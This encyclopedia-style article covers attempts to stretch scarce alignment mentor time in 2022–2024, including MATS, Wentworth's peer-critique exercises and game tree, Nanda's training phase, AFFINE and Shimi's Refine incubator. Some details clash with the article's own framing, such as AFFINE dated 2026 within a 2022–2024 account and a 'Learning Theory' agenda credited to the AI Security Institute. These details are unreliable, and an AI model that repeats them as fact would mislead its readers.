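# Attempts to scale alignment mentorship beyond a few senior researchers, 2022–2024

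## Why mentor time was scarce in 2021 and 2022

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that does well on its training objective and still acts unsafely in a different setting. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, and others reason from first principles about systems that don't exist yet.

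Around 2022 far more people wanted to learn alignment research than established researchers had time to supervise. Over the next two years training programs tried to use less of senior researchers' time by having newcomers criticise one another's plans, letting graduate students supervise, and hiring staff to take over parts of the job. The best-documented program is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS, called SERI MATS until 2023), which places newcomers, whom it calls scholars, with research mentors for about two months or more. Most of the evidence on results comes from the programs' surveys of their own participants.

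### What a mentor supplies

A mentor is a researcher who guides a newcomer's project and judges its direction, often with limited contact. Under the plan in *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022), mentors would meet scholars for one to two hours a week. Mentors would choose the research directions at first, and scholars were expected to find their own as the program went on. In MATS's *AI Value Alignment*, a page for applicants, one mentor offers an hour a week at first and perhaps half an hour later. The mentor also offers to answer most messages within 48 hours and to revise the paper draft in detail, and works closely with scholars on debugging experimental results but rarely looks at their code.

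Newcomers often need help choosing a problem. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* collects conversations from around the time of the first MATS trial. In one of them, an organizer of AI Safety Camp, where teams of newcomers take on a research project, said that participants often picked poor projects. Mentors had also shown little interest in projects that participants devised, which made it hard to get the same mentors back. The camp was about to switch to problems that mentors proposed.

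Once a project is under way, the mentor catches mistakes. In their review of the summer 2023 cohort, MATS staff Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) quote a scholar who attributed more than 90% of the program's effect to time with the mentor, who kept "noticing slight misconceptions about various things". The mentor also judges whether the project is still worth doing. MATS staff call this kind of judgement "taste", and Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in their review of the winter 2023–24 cohort, say it includes knowing when to stop or change a line of research. Someone who has never finished a research project has little basis for judging whether a slow project will eventually produce results.

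Finally, mentors vouch for people. Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, said in an interview that funding was hard to get without a personal recommendation. MATS considers the mentor's opinion when deciding who continues, and outside grantmakers may hear it too. Rocket and colleagues noted that this gives scholars a reason to hide difficulties from the person best placed to help.

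In summer 2023, 61% of scholars said that at least half of the program's value depended on the mentor. Some who gave a lower figure still rated their mentors well, but put more weight on the other scholars and the Berkeley research community. These are the scholars' own estimates, but they leave open the possibility that other people could do part of a mentor's job.

### Few supervisors, and little that money could do

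Introductory teaching had grown quickly. In summer 2021 EA Cambridge, a group in the effective altruism movement, ran an online seminar on the safety of artificial general intelligence for 168 participants, with 28 facilitators. Leading a discussion of set readings is much easier than supervising original research, so mentoring could not expand the way seminars could. One anonymous interviewee in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* guessed in passing that dropping the weakest 5% of alignment researchers would remove about ten people, which implies a field of roughly 200. Only some of those 200 could have supervised anybody. Another interviewee saw few people who combined alignment research with management, as the head of an academic laboratory does, and thought the skills took time to develop.

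People were already discussing whether to pay for more mentoring in early 2019. Mowshowitz and Slepnev had just ended a prize for alignment research, in *Announcement*, after a fourth round worth $20,000, and readders debated in the comments what might work better. One suggested a smaller prize for anyone who had mentored a successful newcomer. Another, Raemon, thought that most people with the capacity to mentor were already doing it. A third agreed and doubted that financial incentives would help, because mentoring would take time away from research and evaluating grants. Pushing senior researchers too hard to mentor was therefore probably a mistake.

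That commenter proposed making better use of the available hours. A mentor could take a team instead of individuals, newcomers could help one another with whatever did not need a senior person, researchers from other fields could teach general research skills, and somebody could write better introductory materials. Vanessa Kosoy, who had written up a "learning-theoretic" research agenda for the prize, replied by offering perhaps four hours a week and asking how to let the right people know. At one to two hours per scholar, that was enough for two to four people. So Raemon's claim was a little too strong, and some of the shortage arose because available mentors and newcomers were not being matched.

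In the interviews, JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, which advised people trying to enter the field, wondered why the main research organizations were not twice their size. He suspected that the reason was not a lack of funding, and pointed to the expense of assessing applicants. Shimi saw plenty of money for research but too few places to do it, and a new organization would need experienced people, whom the field lacked.

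Not everyone agreed. Richard, who had left the field after a period of funded research, named money as the biggest barrier, and Toon, from a defunct project called RAISE, said that newcomers needed a way to pay their bills as well as direction. Both were referring to newcomers' living costs, which a grant can cover much sooner than anyone can gain several years of research experience. The interviews are weak evidence of how senior researchers saw the matter, because the interviewer did not sample at random and was reluctant to take up very senior people's time.

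Alignment also had no settled methods, and one interviewee suggested that senior people might therefore have no more insight than junior ones. A reader of the interviews described a trap in which newcomers who do as they are told cannot bring the field a new approach, while those told to think for themselves mostly come up with familiar ideas. This seems a better argument against mentors choosing research problems than against mentors correcting newcomers' mistakes.

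### The 2021 trial under Evan Hubinger

In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) tried having a senior researcher, Evan Hubinger, mentor participants while it took care of the administration. Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organization. SERI asked facilitators of the Cambridge course to recommend promising participants, interviewed those recommended and handled the logistics. Fourteen people took part.

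Participants began with a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week. Each worked through Hubinger's reading list, then explained and extended in writing an earlier piece of alignment writing he had selected, usually a forum post. Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to spend two months researching problems from his list, alone or in a team.

Hubinger told the interviewer that he spent half an hour a week with each participant in the first stage and, after halving the number of participants, an hour a week with each in the second. Each stage therefore took about seven hours of conversation a week, not counting any time he spent reading participants' writing. SERI had saved him the recruiting, and the written exercise helped him decide which participants should get longer meetings, but neither shortened the meetings themselves.

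Hubinger thought the hardest part of training was giving people a working model of AI and of the safety problem, and that the easiest way to get one was to copy it from somebody else. Reading was not a full substitute, because a reader cannot "poke" at the model to see how it responds. If he is right, training more scholars to the same depth requires more mentors, and he hoped other researchers would adopt his mentoring arrangement.

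### The reasoning behind the 2022 program

For summer 2022 SERI listed six mentors: Hubinger, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. The organizers wrote in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) that they believed one-to-one work with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment theory, and that a reading curriculum alone served many people worse. They preferred scholars to spend the first few months on the mentor's agenda, where they could be useful as research assistants in return for the mentor's time.

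The MATS organizers named mentor time as the limiting constraint in a program that offered each scholar $6,000 for the preparatory stages and $16,000 at the end, plus accommodation and office space. Mentors could shape the program to their preferences and leave whenever they liked. By summer 2023, funding had become a constraint too.

Scarce mentor time also shaped selection. "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant," the organizers wrote. A weak scholar uses hours that a stronger one could have had, while rejecting a strong applicant takes no more of the mentor's time, though the field may lose a researcher without anyone noticing. Before joining the eight-week program in Berkeley, applicants had to answer questions set by each mentor, complete four weeks of part-time reading and discussion, and get through a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor.

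How well the rule works depends on the quality of the tests. Hepburn had told the interviewer that some capable people had no way of showing their ability on an application, and that reviewers, who must be able to justify whom they accept, already worried more about accepting the wrong person than about missing the right one. A commenter on *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* at the Effective Altruism Forum warned that students who might lose their place in mid-July could decide not to apply. The organizers had listed low risk tolerance among the barriers they wanted to remove. The commenter suggested two or three shorter sprints with different mentors, or a guaranteed alternative project. More sprints would have been easier on applicants, but they would probably have used more of the mentors' time, which SERI was trying to save.

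The organizers also hoped that scholars would become able to mentor others. This would eventually ease the shortage, but it did not help people applying in 2022.

### Which parts of the job could move

The later measures each took hold of a different part of the mentor's work.

| Measure | Part of the mentor's work | What the organizers tried |
|---|---|---|
| Peer feedback, from summer 2022 | Criticism of research plans | Spread it over other newcomers |
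| Refine, an incubator, August to November 2022 | Choice of problem and individual supervision | Let participants develop their own directions, without a mentor for each |
| Graduate students and program alumni as mentors, from 2023 | Nearly the whole role | Spread it over people earlier in their careers |
| Extension phases, 2022 to 2024 | Regular meetings | Continue for about four months with fewer of them |
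| Research managers, from winter 2023–24 | Tracking progress, setting goals, finding obstacles | Move it to program staff |

Vouching for people was harder to delegate. In summer 2023, MATS had alumni grade scholars' research plans and treated a grant from an outside funder as a second opinion on the research, but the mentor's endorsement was still one of the main reasons for letting a scholar continue.

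### How the programs measured success

Programs mostly judged these measures by asking people about them afterwards. They often asked how likely respondents were to recommend the service, on a scale of 1 to 10. The net promoter score (NPS) is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Answers of 7 and 8 fall in neither group, so if everyone answers 8, the NPS is zero. In summer 2023, scholars' ratings of their mentors averaged 8.0, with an NPS of +29, while ratings of a preparatory reading course averaged 6.8, with an NPS of −18.

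MATS took two more questions from the coach Lynette Bye's 2020 review of her own work. Respondents estimate the service's "grant equivalent", meaning the sum of money that would have been worth as much to them, and the number of extra productive hours it gave them. In summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues put both questions to scholars who had used the program's one-to-one coaching. The average grant equivalent was $3,705 and the median was $750. The average number of extra hours was 22 and the median was 8. One scholar answered $40,000 and confirmed that it was not a typo. The total for the hours question implies that about thirty people replied, and if the same number answered the question about money, that scholar accounts for roughly a third of the sum. The median better reflects what a typical scholar gained from the coaching. The average would matter more if a few people really did benefit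 enormously, but this kind of survey cannot establish that.

To answer either question, people had to imagine the same weeks without the help, and there was no comparison group to check their guesses against. Answers were noisy even for simpler questions. When scholars were asked before and after the program how many professionals they could approach for advice, one scholar's answer went from 30 to 20 and another's from 0 to 999. The people running the program also asked the questions, and some respondents hoped for a place in the program's next stage, which may have made them generous.

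Mentors' ratings of scholars are a partial check, because mentors have seen the work. But Rocket and colleagues caution that mentors applied different standards, and some did not answer the survey.

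## Group exercises and peer feedback, from summer 2022

In summer 2022 the alignment theorist John Wentworth, one of the six MATS mentors, trained about a dozen scholars at once. Meeting each scholar for an hour or two a week would have taken him 12 to 24 hours a week. He put the scholars in teams and devoted a three-week training period to exercises in which they supplied much of the criticism themselves.

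Wentworth thought that most newcomers began with the same few bad ideas and took about five years to reach plausibly useful work. He guessed that three-quarters of those from machine learning first proposed some version of training an AI to help align AI. He expected people to get past this stage faster if they looked for holes in their own plans and argued with people who disagreed, and more slowly if they became absorbed in the technical details of one approach. These were his impressions from what he called "very limited data".

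### Teams of three

Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and someone who drew ideas out of the other two and wrote them up. Wentworth (2022), in *MATS Models*, explained that few people had even two of these skills. He capped the teams at three because in a larger group someone usually ends up watching instead of taking part. The roles were loose. For example, the theorist had to make sure the mathematics got done, but anyone on the team could do it.

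Much of the training taught scholars to help a teammate without knowing more than the teammate did. In one exercise, a scholar read the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and gave a concrete example of what each sentence might mean, while a partner complained whenever the example was too vague. Wentworth found that practically everyone complained too little. In another exercise, a partner helped a scholar turn an intuition into a mathematical conjecture by asking for examples and repeating the idea back. The partner could not suggest solutions, because a listener can easily replace a half-formed idea with a different one.

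Some exercises needed no critic. For example, scholars estimated how long a program would take to run, then ran it. In another exercise, teams tried to design quick experiments that might reveal something nobody had thought to ask about. They relied heavily on Wentworth to tell them whether they had found one, and he thought the exercise needed more work before other people could use it.

### The Alignment Game Tree

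In the Alignment Game Tree exercise, participants list strategies for aligning AI and write under each one how it could fail. They then propose a patch for each failure, look for failures in the patches, and continue until the list is too long to manage. Then they look for recurring difficulties. About 15 people did this in a single shared document in summer 2022. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many of the others complained that they could not manage it. In the next round, people worked in groups of two or three, with one person proposing and the rest attacking.

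For example, *Alignment Game Tree*, a working document from one run of the exercise, describes a plan in which one model would learn human values by observing the world, and its judgments would then serve as the reward for training a second model. The document lists several objections. Nobody would know whether the first model had learned the right values, and the second might learn to pursue something other than its reward, which is known as the inner alignment problem. The plan might also fail once the second model was smarter than people.

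The proposer might borrow a fix from another plan in the same document, in which researchers inspect the second model's internal workings and discard the model if its goals are bad. A critic could then ask how the researchers would recognise a human value inside a network whose concepts may be quite different from people's. This is close to the first objection, that nobody could check what a model had learned about human values.

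Wentworth calls the underlying difficulty ontology identification, the problem of matching people's concepts to structures inside an AI. He observed that he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at it by different routes. By Wentworth's account, Christiano spent years on approaches that Wentworth considered dead ends, then reached the problem within months of adopting a similar method called builder/breaker. The game tree was meant to bring newcomers to such problems sooner.

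Wentworth also argued against funding every newcomer who wanted to try alignment research, because people who start with the same ideas don't give funders many independent bets. The same objection partly applies to a dozen scholars who converge on ontology identification, though they might attack the problem in different ways. A lot still depends on whether the teacher has picked the right problem.

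### "Shoulder John" and changing projects

Scholars spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say about an idea, an exercise he called training a "shoulder John". *Shoulder Advisors 101*, a primer by a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, describes a shoulder advisor as an imagined copy of someone whose reactions one can call up. On a third day, the scholars did the same exercise with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing had shaped much of the field.

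Hubinger had said that newcomers need to "poke" at a senior researcher's way of thinking to copy it, and these sessions let a whole group do that together. Afterwards, a scholar could imagine what Wentworth would say without taking up his time. But the sessions themselves took a lot of his time, and he advised most groups not to run similar ones.

The rest of the training was less formal. Teams argued about one another's ideas, and Wentworth encouraged scholars to switch to new problems and strategies, which most of them did several times. A reader later asked how the organizers of a planned shared house for AI safety researchers in Berlin could help residents make progress. Wentworth suggested watching how often people changed projects, but added that the measure would stop working once people tried to score well on it.

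Changing projects may improve a scholar's judgement, but it also makes it harder to finish work they can show an employer. More scholars named their publication record as a career obstacle after the summer 2023 program than at its start. After the next program, fewer did. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues suggest in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the winter scholars had more deliberately stuck to publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing course.

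### The estimate of three years saved

By September 2022, Wentworth had the impression that the program had saved the median participant about three of the usual five years. He based this on the scholars' project ideas, which seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. He called the estimate very tentative and subjective.

There was no comparison group, and MATS had chosen the scholars through difficult tests, so some of them might have progressed quickly anyway. Wentworth also judged the ideas himself after teaching the scholars what he looks for, which is probably a bigger problem. Scholars who have learned to predict his objections will bring him ideas that provoke fewer of them, whether or not the objections are correct. Ratings from researchers outside the program who did not know which ideas came from his scholars would have been much more convincing.

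Thomas and Eli surveyed the field's main research approaches in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. Thomas, a scholar in the group, wrote most of his part during the program and said that he had "benefited immensely" from conversations with other scholars, Wentworth, and people he met that summer. His peers clearly helped with the survey, though nobody can measure that help in years saved.

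Apart from the shoulder-advisor sessions, Wentworth expected most of the content to scale well to many more people.

### Would newcomers copy their teachers' mistakes?

One reader worried that a respected mentor might give a newcomer a wrong reason why an idea won't work. The newcomer may never check the reason, and would find it easier to question if it appeared in a paper. Another reader expected ambitious newcomers to see such training as the fastest way into the field. If the most talented people all took it, few would be left to notice an error in what it taught.

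Wentworth replied that he gave his scholars very little feedback on the content of their ideas because he did not want them to defer to him. He thought people should do most of these exercises with peers, whose judgement they would readily question, and learn to find the flaws in their own plans.

Peer feedback addresses the worry about deference in conversation well. It addresses the worry about shared errors less well, because peers often get their objections from the same sources and can repeat a senior researcher's mistake even when that researcher is absent. For example, before the second game tree in the following round, Wentworth pointed participants to Yudkowsky's list of reasons why alignment is likely to fail and to his own posts criticising popular strategies.

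A third reader thought that too many people already had an imaginary Yudkowsky on their shoulder, pushing them to think in a crude version of his concepts. Wentworth said he had chosen the shoulder-advisor framing to keep his views separate from the scholars' own. Several times, when he disagreed with a participant, they replied that their "John model" had predicted his objection. They could evidently anticipate his opinion without adopting it, but he acknowledged that this was only indirect evidence that they had kept their own way of thinking.

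### Would good ideas be dropped too early?

Another objection was that people abandon ideas that might fail, when they should abandon only those that are certain to. Wentworth answered that surprises are certain in a new domain, so a plan that cannot survive them will fail in practice. A specific objection is often one example of a whole class of failures, and showing that the example is unlikely does not address the others. He also thought people overlooked evidence they already had from similar situations.

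Wentworth used such evidence at a later workshop. Participants compared a jury trial to a proposal in which AIs debate each other, and he took the unreliability of juries as a bad sign for debate. One participant was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best argument for debate before dismissing it.

The reader who challenged Wentworth most strongly said that reasoning correctly without experiments is very difficult, and that alignment researchers dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. Wentworth replied that nobody in such an unsettled field would be able to prove that an idea does or doesn't work. He concluded that most people should leave unpromising ideas alone, with perhaps one or two continuing to look at each.

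That is reasonable advice for someone deciding how to spend the next year, but it works for the field only if one or two people do stay behind. Newcomers are also badly placed to judge which ideas are unpromising.

Hubinger disagreed with Wentworth about the ideas themselves. He thought training one AI to point out problems in another's plan was a reasonable direction, but an entire research topic and not yet a solution. If he was right, a newcomer with such an idea needs help finding a manageable question inside it more than encouragement to drop it. One commenter had reached the same conclusion about their own ideas after somebody tried the "shoulder John" exercise with them at a conference.

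### What became of the plan to hand over the teaching

A reader asked Wentworth whether expanding this training was now more valuable than his research. He still prioritized the research, partly because he thought the field would need a settled framework before it could absorb many more researchers. But plans to expand the training for the next round were under way, and he hoped to hand most of the work to others.

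John Wentworth was still teaching the late 2022 round. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists MATS staff as planned teaching assistants who might also help with research mentorship. But in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a day-by-day account by a participant named Rohan, Wentworth gives most of the instructions himself. The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. In the last week, Wentworth commented on participants' plans in front of the group and answered their questions.

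Rohan enjoyed the course and planned to repeat several exercises, but he and some others could not get far with the ones on running and interpreting experiments. Wentworth agreed that many exercises had needed more time or attention than he gave them. He also thought he had run the conjecture workshop badly, because this group needed different help from people he had taught before. Many participants turned an intuitive concept into a precise definition and then stopped, without claiming that anything followed from it. A new teacher could easily read out the same instructions, but would need to know what a conjecture should look like to notice that the group had produced only definitions.

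Wentworth mentored again in summer 2023 but was not among the mentors for winter 2023–24. There seems to be no published account of anyone taking over the whole course from him, but others used parts of it. MATS included builder/breaker in its general curriculum, alongside exercises in breaking problems down by imagining unlimited computing power. Rohan published his notes so that others could run the workshops. Someone who had come across the game tree at a conference organised an afternoon meetup around it, and warned that it might not work so well for people without a basic understanding of AI safety. Rohan had also noticed that participants must already know the main proposals and their weaknesses to play quickly.

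### Neel Nanda's training phase, winter 2023–24

Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. To teach many people at once, he admitted 30 to a remote training phase for the winter 2023–24 program, which ran from 20 November to 22 December. Another 14 joined the training as auditors, knowing that they could not go on to the main program.

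Rocket and colleagues describe three weeks of teaching followed by a two-week research sprint. Nanda did research live while trainees watched, lectured on core techniques and brainstormed open problems. The trainees read four papers in groups, debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all, and worked through research challenges together, often coding in pairs. Each pair took on a project for the sprint. Nanda then accepted ten trainees into the research phase, mostly based on their sprint work, and the accepted pairs continued their projects.

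In the 2021 trial, Hubinger talked to each participant for half an hour a week before choosing among them. Nanda could teach in groups and have trainees help one another until he had chosen, and a lecture takes the same time for 44 people as for ten. Nanda still supervised only ten people longer-term.

The training phase was also a test. Nanda's applicants had already spent about ten hours attempting a small open problem before he admitted them. In the sprint, he could see how they worked over two weeks and with a partner, which he couldn't learn from an application. If the ten who advanced go on to do excellent research, that may only mean that Nanda chose well. The later work of the other 20 trainees and the auditors would be better evidence of what the teaching achieved.

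Rocket and colleagues thought the course was probably worthwhile for people who did not advance, and pointed to the number of auditors and to testimonials from earlier rounds. Jay Bailey, whom Nanda had not selected, said it had helped him firm up his plans and decide whether to pursue interpretability. Itamar Pres, another former trainee, credited it with making him both more confident and more sceptical. MATS chose to publish both accounts. The auditors signed up before they had seen the teaching, so their number mainly reflects what people expected from it.

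Auditors could complete the research sprint, but as far as MATS knew, none did. They may have had less time. Or people may have worked hard for two weeks mainly to earn a place, in which case removing the selection would also remove some of the learning.

### How scholars valued their peers

Scholars at MATS valued one another highly. In summer 2023, 61% credited their mentor with at least half of the program's value. In winter 2023–24, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the program, and half of the others named the cohort of peers. If all 61 respondents answered, about 23 scholars chose mentorship and 19 chose the cohort. Fifteen of the 61 did not pick a most valuable part.

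The 61% and 38% figures come from questions that measure different things, so they don't show a decline. A scholar can rank mentorship first even if it accounts for much less than half of a program's value.

The figures also don't show that peers can replace mentors. Every respondent had a mentor and was judging what mattered most in a program that offered both. Someone who already meets a mentor for two hours a week may get more from another conversation with a peer than from a third hour with the mentor, but still do badly without a mentor. Mentors' tests also helped decide which 15% of applicants MATS accepted that winter, and less carefully selected peers might be less useful to one another.

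Peers and mentors also gave scholars different things. The summer 2023 results suggested that scholars with some existing connection to the field got relatively less from their peers and the Berkeley community, and more from their mentor. Newcomers presumably value a cohort partly for the introductions, which do not help them find flaws in their experiments.

Peers sometimes filled part of the gap. One winter scholar, whose mentor knew the project only at a high level, got enough mentorship from a fellow scholar, from a member of MATS staff and from conversations with the rest of the cohort. The scholar enjoyed the freedom but would have liked the mentor to be more involved. Another scholar, whose mentor gave consistently good advice on direction, thought working alone would have produced far less valuable research.

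Discussion groups did not reliably produce the same benefits. That winter MATS ran seven weekly discussions of AI strategy, and the median scholar attended four. Just over half of the scholars wanted fewer discussions, and many asked for stronger facilitation. One person found the conversation too basic, while another was glad to have met scholars they would not otherwise have met. MATS had enrolled scholars unless they opted out. For the next program, it planned to have them opt in and to give facilitators better guidance.

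At the end of the program, each scholar gave a ten-minute talk, which gave the other scholars more to respond to. Rocket and colleagues report that the average talk received 15 evaluations from fellow scholars, alumni, staff and visiting researchers. This spreads the work of criticism among many people, but the feedback comes after ten weeks of research, too late to change the project much.

### AFFINE, a seminar built on peer tutoring

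In 2026, AFFINE, a month-long seminar on the foundations of alignment, was designed around peer teaching. Its organizers argued that there were too few good mentors and that having one did little to encourage independence. Thirty people took part, most with a background in science or mathematics.

Participants used an app that collected reading material and let them mark the topics they were willing to explain. Anyone who wanted to understand a topic could look for a volunteer and arrange a session. The organizers hoped that explaining an idea would force the tutor to rethink it, and they reported that participants gained most of their new expertise from each other.

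But AFFINE's organizers also credit 19 mentors, who gave talks, ran workshops and offered personal guidance. Some were there throughout and others only for a time. They include Vanessa Kosoy, who had offered four hours of mentoring a week in 2019. It is hard to say how well the tutoring would have worked without the mentors. An app can match someone who wants to learn about Goodhart's law with someone who offers to explain it, but neither may notice if the explanation is wrong.

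The organizers deliberately set no target for research output. At first participants did not believe this and tried to work out what would impress. Telling them plainly that they were there for ambitious theoretical work on questions they could not expect to answer in a month helped more than trying to design the right incentives. The organizers believed that participants eventually thought more freely, and pointed to the number of whiteboards people had filled, but admitted that they could not measure the change.

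They were similarly dismissive of their survey results, though they called them "really good". On ten-point scales, participants gave an average of 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from it. The results are fairly clear evidence that people liked AFFINE and made friends there. They are much weaker evidence that participants taught one another correctly, since someone persuaded of a mistake would also report a large change in understanding.

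The organizers thought the seminar had needed a clearer purpose from the start and a curriculum that opened with the hard problems. They planned to match tutors to learners better, add workshops on builder/breaker, and leave more unscheduled time for talking at whiteboards. They also wanted to give each participant a specific mentor for open-ended guidance.

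## Refine: an incubator without individual mentors, August to November 2022

Refine was a three-month program that began in August 2022. Its five participants had no individual mentors, unlike Wentworth's scholars, who criticised one another's plans but still had him as a mentor. Adam Shimi, who had coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, ran Refine at Conjecture, a young alignment company in London. He chose this design partly because mentors' time was scarce, but also because he wanted people to start their own research agendas and thought that learning the field from an established researcher made this less likely.

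### The case against apprenticeship

Shimi explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Conceptual research here means proposing solutions to alignment and clarifying its basic ideas, rather than running experiments. He thought no existing approach was a full solution, but he expected many to be "productive mistakes" that other people could build on. He also argued from the history of science that difficult discoveries often come from many people who attack a problem in different ways and each find some of the evidence. He concluded that alignment needed far more people working from very different starting points.

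Training programs were not producing such people. Almost all relied on existing conceptual researchers as mentors, and Shimi thought newcomers absorbed their mentors' "ontological commitments", or basic assumptions about what the problem is. For example, a newcomer whose mentor treats alignment as a question about training a single neural network may find it hard to see it as a question about interactions among many AI systems. Shimi described MATS as an "accelerated PhD" that supplied more researchers for established agendas, which was a fair description of its organizers' plan.

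People who tried to work alone instead struggled to get comments on their ideas. Shimi said that the main forum for alignment research gave little feedback even to established researchers, and newcomers rarely knew anyone they could ask. He also thought that people were put off by the false belief that they needed to have read all the earlier work, mastered mathematics and philosophy, or trained in machine learning. His answer was to find unusual and persistent thinkers and give them money and feedback without assigning a topic, much as a startup incubator does for founders.

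Even if variety helps, the history of science doesn't establish how many approaches a small field can support. In April 2023, in the comments under *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, its writer said that with limited resources and little time, the best number was probably five to seven, or even fewer. The writer also thought that combining several existing approaches would cover almost all of the complexity of human values. A MATS organizer replied that the program did not endorse "maximizing originality" and cared equally about broad knowledge and technical depth, but saw some chance that alignment would need a radically new approach. If it does, one successful outsider could justify many failed attempts, but otherwise the same people would have been more useful working on an existing agenda.

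Whether Shimi's claim about mentors holds depends on what the mentors do. One participant in the first MATS trial, which Hubinger mentored, remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than later rounds. This is only one recollection, but it suggests that a mentor can leave people room to explore. A mentor who chooses the problem probably narrows a newcomer's thinking much more than one who only criticises the newcomer's own ideas.

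### Selection, money and the weekly routine

Shimi advertised Refine in April 2022, offering a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports much of this kind of work, paid for the program. Participants worked full-time and in person. Shimi started the program in France because beginning in London would have meant running part of it online for administrative reasons.

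He looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for good startup founders. He then looked for access to unusual ideas, and only after that for an understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two had been deeply involved in the field, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

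Before the program started, participants were to read posts by five established researchers, including Wentworth, Hubinger and Christiano. The first week covered the history and philosophy of science, and the second covered what makes alignment distinctive as a research problem. Conjecture said it aimed to point participants towards the central questions while leaving them plenty of freedom in how to answer.

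For the remaining ten weeks, each participant would propose an idea and discuss it with Shimi. They would identify the idea's assumptions, what was interesting about it and where it failed, then decide whether it was worth extending. If it was, the participant would pursue the questions the discussion had raised; otherwise, they would write the idea up and start on a new one. This resembles Wentworth's exercises in finding holes in a plan, except that Shimi expected people to salvage something from an idea before dropping it.

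Writing up a failed idea at least let other people learn from it. Participants published together on "blog post days", the first on 13 August, after only a week of reading and discussion. By the third, in mid-September, the event was called a "Day/Week".

Shimi also worried that people who felt constantly judged would become anxious. He decided to evaluate participants when he selected them and again after the program, but to focus on helping them in between. Unlike MATS, Refine had no later stage to compete for, so participants had less reason to hide their difficulties, although they would still need grants or jobs afterward.

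### One generalist for five people

Shimi did not match each Refine participant with a researcher who worked on the same topic. In that sense, a reader who compared Refine with MATS was right that Refine's participants "didn't have mentors". But Shimi discussed everyone's ideas with them and described himself as a "generalist mentor", someone who understands the problem well enough to see the strengths and weaknesses of almost any approach.

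An exchange in the comments on *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* illustrates what such a person can do. A newcomer suggested penalising an AI for acquiring more computing power than it had at the start. Shimi asked how anyone could enforce a limit on an AI much smarter than they were. Even if they could, they would have to decide how much computing power to allow. Too little would make the AI less useful than its competitors, so people would choose those instead, while too much might mean the limit no longer guaranteed anything. Even if each task had a safe amount, calculating it might take a lot of resources. Shimi could raise these objections without having worked on the idea himself.

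Shimi hoped that generalists would save conceptual researchers' time, and Refine needed only a little of it. Five of these researchers, including Wentworth, Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants at the end. But Shimi, who was also an alignment researcher with his own agenda, spent a great deal of time selecting the participants, teaching them and giving them feedback. Refine relied on one mentor for five people, and it could not have grown much without other generalists, who may have been no more numerous than specialists.

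Participants weren't free of their teacher's assumptions either. They spent much of the program discussing Shimi's "Unbounded Atomic Optimization", his account of what makes alignment hard, and his "epistemological vigilance", the habit of checking for assumptions that other sciences can rely on and alignment perhaps can't. Both ideas are more general than a research agenda, since someone could accept them and still work on almost anything. But they are opinions about what kind of problem alignment is, which is what Shimi had said mentors pass on.

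### No radically different agendas

Shimi reported the results in *What I Learned Running Refine* on 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the program ended. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping the field grow instead of doing the research). The fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi had set out to create researchers with radically different agendas, and by that standard he scored the program 0 out of 5.

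Shimi was still pleased with much of what had happened. All five participants said in an exit survey that they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had met many researchers and other newcomers and become more productive, some in their writing and others in developing ideas. They had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting. He expected most of them, and perhaps all, to contribute to the field.

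The survey has the usual weaknesses, and Shimi could hardly have kept the answers anonymous with only five respondents. The posts are better evidence because anyone can read them. *Refine*, a forum page that collects writing connected with the program, lists 19 posts by participants, of which Bricman wrote eight and Chin seven. The page is incomplete, but output evidently varied a lot from person to person. The kind of work varied too. Bricman's posts included proposals for supervising AI systems, while Chin's included a course summary and a newcomer's guide to the field, which may be very useful but isn't a new approach to alignment.

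Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, but others gave negative feedback. Shimi gave more weight to the praise because he thought people in the field were negative by default. He might be right, but he did not say how many people made each kind of comment. He had originally planned to ask the five outside researchers whether the work excited them, and the retrospective does not include their individual answers. Some participants had already worked in alignment before Refine, so not all of their understanding came from the program.

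### What Shimi would have changed

Shimi blamed the result on a failure to optimize for the target. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, where people already shared many assumptions. The five participants came from countries that other programs did not reach in person, but he saw no chance that such advertising would bring in a linguist or a sociologist. Even PIBBSS, a program that brought researchers from other disciplines into alignment, had trouble attracting social scientists.

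He also thought the selection process should have been stricter. Someone going straight from a three-month program to independent conceptual research must want to start immediately, be able to cope with the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, generate their own ideas, and change their mind when they are wrong. Most participants did well on these traits overall, but each of them needed to improve on at least one.

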